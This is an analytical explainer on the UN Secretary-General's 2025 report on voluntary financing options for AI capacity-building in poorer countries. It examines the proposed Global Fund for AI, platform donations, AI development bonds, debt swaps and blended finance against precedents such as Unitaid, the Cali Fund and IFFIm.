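# The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on voluntary financing for AI capacity-building

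## Why the General Assembly asked for the report, and the gap it describes

AI capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data, models and institutions it needs to use, adapt and govern AI. In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a 20-page report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), on how to pay for this in countries with little AI capacity. He proposes a Global Fund for AI with initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion, several other ways of raising money, and a platform where funders could coordinate.

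Guterres submitted the report's options "for consideration" by the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. The options were not binding, so the Assembly could take them up, change them or ignore them. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which the Assembly set up on 1 January 2025, was responsible for the work. Amandeep Singh Gill heads the office, according to the office itself. The UN's progress page for this task, *Objective 5.9*, lists submitting the report as the only milestone and marks it completed.

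### From a fund to a set of options

The request came from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to its resolution 79/1. Successive drafts show that governments backed away from a fund in a little over three months. Under the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, the Secretary-General would establish a fund under his own authority and open it in 2025, with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions. The fund would have paid for data sets, training, and enough computing power to run existing models on local data. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* reports that states showed interest at that month's consultations but wanted to know more about what the fund would add and how it would affect their budgets.

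The second revision of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, still included the fund but did not specify an amount. By 11 July, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) had replaced the fund with only an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". This revision went to governments under the silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline. The sentence before that invitation had also changed, from encouraging "increased public and private investment" in June to seeking investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy" in July.

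The best-known proposal for a fund came after the drafters had already taken one out. It appeared in September 2024 in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group that Guterres had formed the previous October. The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", the gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot, rather than to guarantee computing power "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". A country that could not get the means elsewhere would have enough to understand the technology, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. The advisory body also hoped that working together on capacity might build habits of cooperation and give countries with different rules a reason to agree on common templates for governing data and models.

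The fund would take cash and in-kind contributions from public and private sources. A company could provide computing time, training, models or curated data below the market price. The fund would pool these contributions and distribute them, partly through a network of UN-affiliated training centres that the Advisory Body also proposed. The suggested uses included shared computing for training and fine-tuning models (training existing models further, for instance on local data), test environments, safety tools, and a library of models and data sets. One example was a small model that could train farmers in their own language. The fund would have an independent board with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. The Advisory Body pointed to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, the physics laboratory CERN, and the Global Fund that fights AIDS, tuberculosis and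 malaria as examples of how the fund could work.

The recommendation doesn't specify the size of the fund. A box earlier in the same document estimates the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind gifts, which was less than 1 per cent of private AI investment in 2023. In his own report, Guterres quotes the sentence just before this estimate but omits the estimate.

Guterres had welcomed the proposal at the time, saying in a UN video message for the launch that he fully supported the Advisory Body's recommendations. Governments took up the proposal only in part. In paragraph 63 of the adopted Compact, which the UN progress page reproduces, they changed July's invitation to a request and brought the fund back as something to consider. They asked him to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that "take into account" the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund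 and are "complementary to relevant United Nations funding mechanisms".

Each of these words marks a concession. "Options" leaves the decision with the Assembly, whereas the April draft would have had the Secretary-General set up the fund himself. "Voluntary" rules out a levy or a share of the UN's compulsory dues, though this concession is smaller than it looks, because the April fund was also voluntary and the Advisory Body never asked for a tax. "Innovative" directs attention away from ordinary aid budgets, and Guterres reads it this way when he writes of additional sources of support at a time of fiscal constraint. "Take into account" required him only to consider a fund, which he could then have dropped. "Complementary" protects the UN's existing funds from competition from a new one.

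The main fund of that kind is the Joint SDG Fund, a pooled fund (one that combines several donors' money under one set of rules) for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development aims for 2030. The Advisory Body found that since 2017 UN entities had received $223 million from the fund, while private donors had given it $83,155, with nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. Its digital stream had paid for one project, worth $250,000. Technology companies might well give more readily to a fund devoted to AI than to one that covers everything from hunger to clean energy, but the UN's experience with the kind of donor paragraph 63 relies on has been poor.

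In the same paragraph, the Assembly also asked Guterres to consult "potential contributors and the United Nations system". That list leaves out the countries that would receive the money, though they would be able to respond in the Assembly afterwards. Guterres states, in almost the same words as the mandate, that he developed the options in consultation with both groups. He names no government, foundation or company that took part, and the report does not indicate whether any prospective donor liked the idea of a fund. For details of the consultation, he refers readers to "Overview of consultation process", one of five reference documents that accompany the report on UN ODET's *Publications* page.

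### Five tiers and a minimum

Guterres divides what a country needs into foundations (computing power, data sets, models and skills) and enablers (a national AI strategy and international cooperation). He places countries in five tiers of AI maturity and describes what a country must do to move up from each one.

| Tier | Typical situation | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Usually no strategy, or none with a plan behind it; unreliable power and internet; hardly any structured data or expertise | (starting point) |
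| 1, "AI experimenters" | Often a strategy; basic computing in universities or government; pilots in health, education and farming | Minimum computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models; a phased road map; a national AI centre |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or similar; a strategy in progress; first start-ups | More computing; priority sectors with uses that show their value; stronger data governance |
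| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use in business and public services; stable energy; advanced cloud access | AI as part of economic planning; money for start-ups to grow; laws on privacy, discrimination and security |
| 4, "AI developers" | Home-built foundation models (large general models on which others build); leading research | Capacity to train large models; advanced hardware; an active part in setting standards |

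The step from tier 0 to tier 1 matters most for the financing proposals. To take it, a country needs what Guterres calls the "minimum irreducible AI capacity", a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, together with a national strategy and international collaboration. He argues that a government with this capacity could pilot AI in public services, write informed laws, build data sets that fit the country, keep more of its talented people at home and take a real part in international talks on AI rules.

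Guterres says this can't simply be left to investors, because they look at risk-adjusted returns, meaning what a project should earn after allowing for the chance of losing their money. Countries in tiers 0 and 1 typically lack solid digital infrastructure, so those returns are often too low, and private loans are extremely hard to get. He suggests that these countries start with a little local computing power, supplemented by cloud services and paid for from domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid. In higher tiers, development finance becomes workable and some investors willing to wait for returns may appear. By tier 4, private shareholders and lenders often finance the growth.

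Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) set out much the same order in *Financing the AI Triad*, a white paper from Oxford. They see limited commercial incentives in the first stage, mixed public and private money in the second, and a bigger role for private capital only in the third. But they would lend to governments from the start, alongside grants for technical help. The corporate commitments they list also fit the pattern. Microsoft promised $300 million to South Africa, $1.7 billion to Indonesia and $1.3 billion to Mexico, all middle-income countries, while Google offered $37 million for all of Africa.

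That is suggestive, but Guterres himself gives no figures on returns, and his claim is partly true by definition. He describes a tier 0 country partly as one where private companies' support for AI capacity is "extremely low to non-existent". A poor country that attracted a large private data centre would therefore fit the tier less well, so it could hardly count as a counterexample.

Governments had asked for more investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", but if Guterres is right, private investors will mostly stay away from the places with the greatest need. He therefore calls public investment essential in his closing remarks. Civil society groups go further. In the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a coalition of them accepts the point about high risk and low return, and concludes that the money must come from international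 public finance. Bot Populi's *global digital compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* criticises the Compact on the same grounds, citing internet access as a precedent. By 2023 mobile broadband networks reached all but 5 per cent of the world's population, yet 38 per cent lived within coverage and did not use it. If AI follows the same pattern, private money could build the infrastructure and still leave many people out.

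### The evidence of need and of existing money

For the scale of the need Guterres relies on one statistic, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states had no national AI strategy (roughly 114 countries), and among the least developed countries the share was 84 per cent. This is a thin measure. A strategy is a document, and Guterres himself remarks that many countries which have one still lack a clear plan for carrying it out. It may also be the wrong ingredient to count. When the Advisory Body asked about 70 experts in August 2024 what held poorer countries back, they put weak communications infrastructure first and lack of computing power second. Lack of effective domestic policy came twelfth out of thirteen. The same document has a fact that bears more directly on the gap: of the 100 most powerful computing clusters in the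 world, none was in a developing country. (Many of those clusters are of limited use for advanced AI, so even this is a proxy.)

Guterres cites two large funding announcements from early 2025. The Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali, resolved to establish a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched 200 billion euros of investment in AI. He warns that many such announcements remain preliminary and that several came without a clear source of money. The African fund still appeared preliminary ten months after the summit, when Velasco and colleagues described it as something that leaders had "proposed". The largest funded multi-donor commitment on their list is only $400 million, to start Current AI, a venture of governments, philanthropies and technology companies to create public data sets and open tools.

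The European sum is a target for attracting investment, not a budget. The European Commission announcement that Guterres links to describes an initiative to "mobilise" 200 billion euros, and the money was meant for Europe. The sum is a useful sign of how fast rich regions are moving, but it is almost no guide to what a country in tier 0 can draw on.

The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. Guterres counts 48 vulnerable states outside Africa, ten of them least developed countries, that might get nothing from the recent announcements even if the African fund came into being and covered all 54 countries on the continent. The number of vulnerable states left out is probably higher for as long as that fund has no money.

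Few governments dispute that a gap exists. In the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summary, the co-chairs of the UN's 2026 talks on AI governance listed persistent divides in computing power, data and skills among the points of emerging agreement. The gap is harder to measure. Guterres doesn't assign countries to tiers, which is understandable in a document for the General Assembly, since few governments would want to be labelled "nascent", but it means no one can say how many countries need to reach the minimum. The tiers also have no numerical thresholds, and no rule for classifying a country that has a good strategy but an unreliable electricity supply. He says only that tiers 0 and 1 probably consist mostly of the UN's vulnerable groups, which are a rough guide at best because one of them, the small island developing States, includes a country as advanced in AI as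 Singapore.

The Secretary-General also gives no cost for the minimum capacity. He writes that its size may vary with population, national income and other factors, but that he expects it to be similar in scale everywhere in the initial stages. That may be true of a national AI centre and a strategy team, but it is harder to believe of skills and data when the least developed countries include both Tuvalu, with around ten thousand people, and Ethiopia, with well over a hundred million. Without a cost per country or a number of countries, readers cannot work out whether $1 billion to $3 billion is too little, enough or more than enough. Velasco and colleagues found no published study that systematically examines which kinds of financing succeed or fail in building AI capacity in low-income countries, or in what order to pay for data, models and computing power.

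## The proposed Global Fund for AI and the ways to fill it

Guterres gives a total for the fund but not the cost of the things it would buy. He writes that an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion could take a group of countries from tier 0, "AI nascent", to tier 1 within two to four years and help some of them towards tier 2. Countries that got that far would qualify more easily for development finance. He suggests giving the fund a limited life, with benchmarks and an exit strategy, so it could then close.

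### What the money would buy

He doesn't say how many countries the group would include. If the fund divided its money evenly among the 92 states that the UN counts as vulnerable, each would get about $11 million to $33 million. Among 30 countries, each would get about $33 million to $100 million. Fees would reduce these amounts slightly. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) lists the fees for a new UN biodiversity fund. The office charges 1 per cent of each deposit, and the organisations that run projects may add 7 per cent for indirect costs. With the same fees, each of the 92 states would get about $10 million to $30 million.

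With $11 million, a country could pay for more than forty projects like the $250,000 one that the Joint SDG Fund's digital stream supported. That is a substantial budget for training officials, writing a strategy, cleaning up public data and renting cloud computing, but it is small compared with commercial infrastructure. Microsoft's $300 million promise to South Africa is about nine times the upper figure, and the $37 million that Google offered for all of Africa is close to what a single country would get at the top of the range. Population also matters a great deal, since $11 million would come to more than $1,000 a person in Tuvalu but less than eleven cents in Ethiopia.

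The total is in line with the Advisory Body's estimate of $350 million to $1 billion a year, or $700 million to $4 billion over two to four years. The time limit is harder to defend. Guterres writes that AI skills need constant updating and therefore "ongoing investment", and a computing centre needs electricity, repairs and staff every year. He expects other finance to take over as countries advance, but private loans are still extremely hard to get in tier 1, so a country could "graduate" from the fund and still depend on aid.

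### Who would run it

An administrative agent would hold the money. In the UN's existing pooled funds, the agent signs the agreements, keeps the accounts and makes payments when a steering committee asks, but doesn't choose the projects. The AI fund's steering committee would consist of donors, UN agencies and other stakeholders, including representatives of the recipients. Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests".

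Guterres doesn't say how many seats each group would have on the committee, or whether the committee could overrule the panels. The Advisory Body had wanted civil society and companies on an independent board alongside governments. Under his plan, civil society is guaranteed a place only in the advisory group.

The Secretary-General wants contributions and decisions to be public, with a yearly report on results, real-time independent evaluations and open data. Yet the fund would report its spending only "in the aggregate". Donors to UN pooled funds already get more detail than that, because the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office publishes each contributor's deposits and each organisation's reported spending online.

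### Grants from governments and foundations

Voluntary grants from governments and philanthropies would form the fund's core, but this is a poor time to raise them. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, a paper for United Nations University, cite preliminary figures showing that aid from the main donor countries fell 23.1 per cent in 2025 after inflation, the largest annual fall on record. Member states also owed the UN about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, more than the AI fund's lower target.

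Still, governments have recently filled pooled funds of this size, so $1 billion isn't out of reach if donors want the fund. The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, has about $2 billion in core capital, and the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund receives roughly $500 million to $600 million a year. But the Pandemic Fund's donors had just lived through COVID-19, and the harm a country suffers from missing data sets is much harder to picture.

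### A small percentage from technology platforms

Guterres's most original idea is that a consortium of major technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". On a $100 purchase, that is between one and five cents. The sums needed are large all the same:

| Amount to raise | Transactions needed at 0.01% | Transactions needed at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
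| $1 billion | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
| $3 billion | $30 trillion | $6 trillion |

If the platforms paid over four years, they would need a quarter of these volumes each year. The lowest requirement would then be $500 billion a year.

Whether that is realistic depends on what counts as a relevant transaction, which Guterres doesn't define. It could be everything customers buy through an online marketplace, or only what the platform earns. If a marketplace keeps 10 per cent of each sale as its fee, a contribution of 0.05 per cent of the full price would cost it 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Shareholders might well notice that, although Guterres expects the contribution to be "virtually imperceptible" to them.

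The Secretary-General cites the "successful airline ticket charge implemented by Unitaid", which has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, as evidence that tiny charges can add up. Unitaid is an agency that works to make treatments and tests for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis cheaper and easier to get. Governments, not Unitaid, implement the charge, and passengers have to pay it.

France introduced its version on 1 July 2006. The Leading Group's *Information sheet on the airline-ticket levy* (2023) calls it an "obligatory levy", originally between €1 and €40 a ticket depending on distance and class. Unitaid describes it as applying to all passengers on all flights out of France. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition (2019) has rules for deciding which airline is liable for the tax when carriers share a flight, which a donation would not require.

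The charge is voluntary only in that governments choose whether to adopt it. Brookings (2016) describes it as a domestic tax that participating countries have agreed to coordinate. Franczak and Abrar list only nine countries besides France that had adopted it by 2024, with revenue still concentrated among a few contributors. According to the Leading Group, France supplied almost 60 per cent of Unitaid's resources in the organization's early years. The French tax raised €164.7 million in 2007 and €172.9 million in 2008, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. In 2023 it raised around €370 million, of which €210 million went to Unitaid.

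The ticket tax supports one part of Guterres's case, that a small charge on a large volume of sales can raise substantial money without driving customers away. The French government and the Court of Audit both looked for damage to air traffic and found none. Because the tax is required by law, it doesn't show that companies would pay voluntarily.

Universal service funds, his other model, have the same weakness. Telephone companies pay into a national fund that subsidises service for people who would otherwise be too expensive to reach. In the United States, the Communications Act requires these payments, stating that carriers of interstate telecommunications "shall contribute". The money also stays in the country that collects it, whereas the AI fund would send it abroad.

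Guterres describes the platform contribution as "donation-based rather than taxation-based" and says only that it could draw inspiration from the scale and impact of these schemes. But their scale depends heavily on compulsory payments.

### What happened when similar schemes were voluntary

A direct comparison comes from air travel, where Unitaid funded MassiveGood, a campaign that invited people to add a donation for the same diseases when they booked a trip. Bill Clinton and the then UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, fronted the launch, and a fairly wide range of booking channels offered the donation option. PhocusWire's *MassiveGood charity project axed* reports that the campaign raised just $300,000 in under two years. The foundation behind it had spent nearly $20 million, according to a Financial Times report quoted in KFF's *Campaign To Elicit Donations For Health Projects From Airline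 Travelers Winds Down*.

The Cali Fund is a closer test than MassiveGood, which relied on individual travellers, because Guterres is thinking of companies. Governments agreed on the fund at UN biodiversity talks in 2024. It is meant to be funded by companies, such as drug makers, that profit from digital records of genetic material. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity decision that created the fund, these companies "should contribute" at a suggested rate of 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue, but they have no legal duty to pay.

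The designers of the UN biodiversity fund said it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026, about twenty months after it opened, it had received $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Its only deposit in 2025 was $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a British firm.

The scheme is especially relevant because AI companies are among those it covers. Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, modelled payments from 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries. If all of them paid, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year. In the scenario modelled as realistic voluntary uptake, it would receive about $0.9 billion. Information services and AI companies would contribute 25.2 per cent of the larger sum (roughly $900 million) but only 11.1 per cent of the smaller one (roughly $100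 million). They would therefore give about 11 cents of every dollar requested, compared with nearly 50 cents for drug companies. Actual receipts are a tiny fraction of the voluntary estimate.

Companies and observers give several reasons for holding back. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Others want safeguards on how the fund spends the money, or fear paying twice because of national rules. A drug industry federation objects that the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how its members use the data. The worries about competitors and safeguards would apply almost unchanged to an AI fund.

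Makowska-Curran notes from earlier research, however, that voluntary schemes tend to start slowly and then speed up, because joining does more for a company's reputation once others have joined. Larger companies that sell directly to the public are also more likely to take part. A few famous platforms fit that description better than thousands of biotechnology firms do, and if they pledged together, none would have to worry about paying while its rivals did not. Landry thinks it is too early to call the Cali Fund a failure. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the conference president's draft decision for the October 2026 biodiversity conference, keeps the suggested rates and proposes a working group to develop the scheme further.

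That reply makes a joint pledge by a handful of companies plausible. It is less helpful for a fund that needs at least $1 billion and is meant to move countries up a tier in two to four years, because a slow start could use up most of that time. Planning spending around the platform money would be risky before companies had signed commitments to provide it.

A compulsory version could still be voluntary in the way Unitaid's is, because each government would choose whether to join and only companies in participating countries would have to pay. That would arguably fit the Assembly's request for "voluntary" options. It would also be difficult, since Franczak and Abrar report that attempts to create new levies of this kind, including one for climate damage, have not succeeded. They give one example of an industry that accepted an international levy. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tons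 of oil a year by sea must pay into compensation funds for spills, and in exchange the rules cap shipowners' liability and make claims predictable. Guterres offers technology companies new markets in the long run, a vaguer benefit that a company could enjoy without contributing.

### Digital assets and development banks

The second new source would be small voluntary contributions from exchanges that trade digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and from other services built on blockchains (shared digital ledgers). Guterres gives no rate and no estimate of the proceeds. He finds the idea fitting because many blockchain operations use a lot of computing power and have links to the infrastructure behind AI. That might justify asking these businesses for money, but it gives them little incentive to contribute. All the problems of the platform donation apply here, and income tied to trading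 would rise and fall with the market. COVID-19 showed that even air travel is vulnerable to such swings.

Co-financing with multilateral development banks, which are development lenders owned jointly by many governments, has a better record. The fund would provide grants and a bank would add loans for the same purpose. Franczak and Abrar report that about $885 million in grants from the Pandemic Fund brought in around $6 billion from other sources, or nearly $7 for each dollar. Their summary table gives a lower ratio of about four to one. At these ratios, a $1 billion AI fund would bring in another $4 billion to $7 billion.

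Co-financing loans wouldn't go into the fund, although Guterres lists co-financing among the ways to capitalise it. The loans would increase what countries could spend alongside the fund, and the countries would have to repay them. The Pandemic Fund's total also includes money from recipient governments, some of which they might have spent anyway. Co-financing suits tier 0 countries least, because by Guterres's account development finance becomes more workable only as countries move up the tiers.

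The banks have spent the past decade financing broadband, data centres, digital identity systems and regulation in poorer countries, according to NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs*, which nonetheless questions whether they are set up to finance the use of AI on a large scale. A loan for a power line or a data centre that several ministries will use seems a sensible complement to a grant for training staff. A loan for an early experiment with AI is riskier for the borrower, which may not yet know what it needs.

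### Paying for results

Guterres proposes performance-based grants, which the fund would pay out as countries reached agreed results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. Under that model, a committee of national stakeholders in each country designs a programme, and an independent panel of health, development and finance experts reviews it. Further payments depend on meeting targets and using the money properly. Monitors on the ground and an independent inspector general provide oversight.

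This fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, an average of close to $3 billion a year, which is about what the whole AI fund would total at the top of its range. It also receives some money from compulsory levies. According to Friends of the Global Fund Europe (2025), France is the only country that gives part of its taxes on air tickets and financial transactions directly to both this fund and Unitaid.

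The Leading Group credits it with providing antiretroviral treatment for 3.3 million people, detecting and treating 8.6 million new cases of infectious tuberculosis, and supplying 230 million mosquito nets in its first decade. These figures are good evidence that a large pooled fund can deliver. They are little evidence for payment by results, because ordinary grants of the same size might also have bought medicines and nets. Guterres cites no comparison of similar programmes under the two kinds of grant, which would be needed to separate the effect of payment by results from that of the money itself.

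The method also depends on having measurable results that matter. An inspector can check how many people receive treatment, and doctors know what the treatment does for them. For AI, Guterres suggests possible milestones in a footnote on debt relief: a minimum of computing infrastructure, a set number of trained professionals, or a national strategy by a certain date. These are easy to verify, but a government could still earn its payments by buying servers that nobody uses, training people who then emigrate, and publishing a strategy it never carries out.

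The fund could use better measures, such as how much of the computing time researchers and ministries use, how many trainees still work in the country two years later, or whether a public service built with AI is still running after the pilot. Some of these results take years to appear, which is a problem for a fund that might last only two to four years. Guterres also wants the annual report to analyse how changes in AI capability affect development, which would be very hard to establish in that time.

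Payment by results can also work against the countries that most need help. A tier 0 government has few experts and little spare cash, so it is the most likely to miss a target and the least able to carry on without the next instalment. Guterres partly allows for this by keeping traditional grants, which he says give such countries predictability and let them plan. The fund could combine the two, with a guaranteed grant for staff, electricity and basic equipment and a smaller payment that depends on whether people use these resources. He doesn't say how the fund would divide its money between grants and payment by results.

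## Bonds, debt relief, private co-investment and coordination

Guterres also describes ways of paying for AI capacity that could work alongside the Global Fund for AI or without it. Governments could borrow against their own future aid, cancel debts in return for spending on AI, or share the risk of investing in local companies. He proposes a platform for funders to coordinate and a system for matching donated services with countries that want them.

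### Borrowing against future aid

AI development bonds would give countries money at once while donors paid for it over many years. The model is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which has raised money this way since 2006 for Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Each donor government signs a legally binding pledge to make yearly payments (IFFIm, 2024). Guterres says these pledges last 10 to 20 years, although Canada's lasts 8 and Spain's lasts 30. The facility, whose finances the World Bank manages, then sells bonds to investors, and Gavi spends the proceeds on vaccines. The facility repays the investors with interest as the donors' payments arrive.

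Most of the bonds last only three to five years, so the facility sells new ones partly to pay off old ones, which can make its totals misleading. By April 2026 it had raised $11.3 billion from investors, according to IFFIm (2026), against donor pledges of $9.7 billion. But only $6.6 billion had reached Gavi's programmes by July, according to Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026).

Bonds bring money forward; they don't add to it. Suppose donors promise $100 million a year for ten years, and investors accept 4 per cent interest, the rate on a $1 billion bond that the facility sold in April 2026. The value of the promise today is

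100/1.04 + 100/1.04² + … + 100/1.04¹⁰ ≈ $811 million.

If an AI fund borrowed all of this, it could spend $811 million immediately, and the other $189 million of the donors' $1 billion would go to investors as interest.

In practice the AI fund would probably have to borrow less. Donors pay the immunisation facility less than they pledged if a recipient country falls six months behind on its payments to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). To protect investors, the facility keeps its debt, minus its cash, below 73.4 per cent of the present value of its pledges. Under the same limit, the AI fund could spend about $595 million at the start and some of the remainder later. To start with $1 billion, the lower end of Guterres's range, it would need pledges of about $168 million a year for ten years.

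Donors have reasons to accept the interest. Under European Union accounting rules, a long-term pledge counts as government spending only when the government pays the money, and the facility's borrowing doesn't count as the donor's debt. Early money can also save children who would die before later vaccines arrived, and it can lower prices. In 2007 the facility enabled Gavi to pay manufacturers $191 million upfront for a five-in-one vaccine, and an independent evaluation in 2011 credited the facility's funding with more competition and lower prices.

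These reasons are weaker for computing hardware. Velasco and colleagues note that technology usually gets cheaper, so a country that waits may get better equipment for less. A fund that borrowed to buy chips early would therefore pay interest and miss the lower price. If the chips lasted five years and the donors paid over ten, half the payments would still be due when the chips needed replacing. A $1 billion fund would also be a small customer for chip makers, so it would be unlikely to bring prices down as Gavi did.

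Borrowing makes more sense for buildings, power connections and cables, which last much longer than machines, and perhaps for training teachers who can then train others. Guterres recommends the bonds particularly for data centres, which include long-lived buildings and short-lived machines. But large data centres mostly belong in the higher tiers, where loans are easier to get, so the bonds seem a poor fit for the tier 0 countries he most wants to help.

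An AI bond would probably attract investors more easily than donors. In April 2026, investors placed $3.8 billion in orders for the immunisation facility's $1 billion bond. Donors have been much more hesitant. Gavi sought $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion in new long-term pledges to the facility for 2026 to 2030, and reports that it secured around $800 million from six governments. An AI bond would depend on similar pledges, probably from many of the same governments, but would lack the facility's twenty-year record of saving lives.

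### Cancelling debt in exchange for AI spending

In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of what a country owes, and the country agrees to spend money on a purpose they both support. Guterres suggests that creditor governments could cancel debt in exchange for "equivalent investments" in AI infrastructure, skills and institutions, which he says would provide "immediate fiscal relief". But a swap frees money in the country's budget only if the required spending is smaller than the payments it no longer has to make. If the country was never going to make those payments, the swap adds a new expense without freeing any money.

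Even when the sums are equal, a swap can help a country that is short of dollars, because it usually replaces payments in foreign currency with spending in local currency, as the IMF staff study *Debt-for-Climate Swaps* (Chamon, Klok and colleagues, 2022) points out. This benefit is smaller for AI, because poor countries generally have to import chips and cloud services. A swap would be better used to pay trainers and people who prepare local data.

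Chamon and colleagues also compare swaps with grants, using an example that works as well for AI as for climate. A country owes 100. When the debt falls due, there is an even chance that it will have 115 available and an even chance that it will have only 90. A donor wants it to carry out a project that costs 20, and can either give it a grant of 20 for the project or cancel 20 of its debt. If the country has 115, the result is the same: the project goes ahead, the creditors get all they are owed, and the country keeps 15. If it has only 90, the form of help matters:

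| Form of help | Money for the project | Money for the creditors |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 20 | 90 |
| Swap, project has first claim | 20 | 70 |
| Swap, project and creditors share the shortfall | 18 | 72 |
| Swap, creditors have first claim | 10 | 80 |

The grant pays for the project in every case because the country can't use it for anything else. With a swap, the project has to compete with the remaining creditors for the country's money. Without a first claim on that money for the project, the donor would have to cancel 30 instead of 20 to make sure it went ahead. That would cost more than the grant, and the extra debt relief would make the remaining debt safer for lenders who contributed nothing.

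A swap can be cheaper than a grant if the project does have first claim. The 20 of debt that the donor cancels is worth only 19 on the market, because lenders already expect some losses, and the other creditors bear more of the cost in a bad year. Belize may have given marine conservation first claim in 2021, when it tied its promise to fund the work to a loan insured by a US government agency, so that breaking the promise could have put the loan in default too. A similar arrangement is possible for AI, but it would be a lot of legal work to protect the budget of a national AI centre.

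Guterres also suggests that many creditors could jointly offer comprehensive debt relief tied to AI commitments. For a country that can't repay its debts, Chamon and colleagues prefer a broad restructuring to a swap, but they see a case for linking it to climate spending only when that spending makes the country much more likely to repay. Storm protection might do this for a small island, but a first set of AI pilots almost certainly wouldn't. It would therefore be better to give a country that can't repay relief without the AI condition. The country may well have more urgent uses for the money. *From Galápagos to the Gulf of Guinea* (Masha and Duran, 2026) cites a UN estimate that 34 of Africa's 54 countries spend more on servicing debt than on health or education.

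Chamon and colleagues still accept a practical argument for swaps. A creditor may be willing to cancel a debt but not to give a grant or join a wider restructuring, and in that case a swap is better than nothing.

Debt swaps may not free up much money, though. Chamon and colleagues count well over 100 swaps since the late 1980s, but cite a 2017 total of only $2.6 billion in debt, which produced about $1.2 billion of spending on nature or development. Some recent deals are much larger. In 2023, Ecuador retired $1.6 billion of bonds at about 40 cents on the dollar and secured $450 million for conservation in the Galápagos. The bonds were that cheap because investors had little confidence in Ecuador's debt. Gabon paid 87 cents on the dollar the same year, didn't reduce the face value of its debt, and expected to save $163 million over 15 years.

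Côte d'Ivoire's debt swap is a more relevant example for spending on skills. With a World Bank guarantee, the country replaced €400 million of expensive loans and set aside the savings for more than thirty schools. Masha and Duran report that it would pay €330 million less over the first five years, but they estimate the present-value gain at only about €60 million or more. Most of the relief came from postponing payments. They also cite a study that found an ordinary mix of World Bank and market loans could have saved more.

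The nearest precedent for AI is an agreement between Egypt and China, worth about $1.2 billion, covering digital transformation, healthcare and climate action. Masha and Duran say the results of Egypt's swaps are still unfolding. None of these four countries is among the least developed, where the need for basic AI capacity is greatest. Masha and Duran also find that small swaps are often worse value than grants or cheap loans because of the cost of designing, guaranteeing and monitoring them. A swap for one country's minimum AI capacity would probably be small.

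### Private money after the minimum

Blended finance uses public or charitable money to lower the risk for private investors. Suppose an AI company that reads X-rays for hospitals needs $10 million. A public fund could invest $3 million and agree to take the first losses, while private investors put in $7 million. If the company failed and its assets sold for $7 million, the private investors would get all their money back. Guterres suggests something similar for local AI companies, combining grants with knowledge of the local market. His model is the Innovation Bridge, an initiative of the World Food Programme and the UN Capital Development Fund.

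He also suggests securitising local bank loans. A bank would lend to a number of AI projects, and an international public lender would buy the loans whose borrowers were paying on time. It would bundle them into securities and sell these to investors, who would receive the borrowers' repayments. The bank would get its cash back early and, in return, promise to finance more AI projects. This could help a bank that has good borrowers but no money left to lend. As with other securitisation, a bank that expects to sell its loans has less reason to check borrowers carefully, so the buyer would be wise to make it keep a share of each loan.

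Guterres expects these methods to become viable only after a country has the minimum AI capacity, and the way they work supports his view. Taking the first loss protects an investor when a company does badly, but the company still needs electricity, trained staff and customers. Securitisation needs a stock of sound loans, which a country without AI companies doesn't have. Even in better-developed markets, investors can be slow to commit. In November 2025, business leaders at a summit linked to the G20 group of major economies announced a $100 million blended fund for African start-ups. iAfrica reported that the organisers were still settling the main investors' commitments and the fund's governance.

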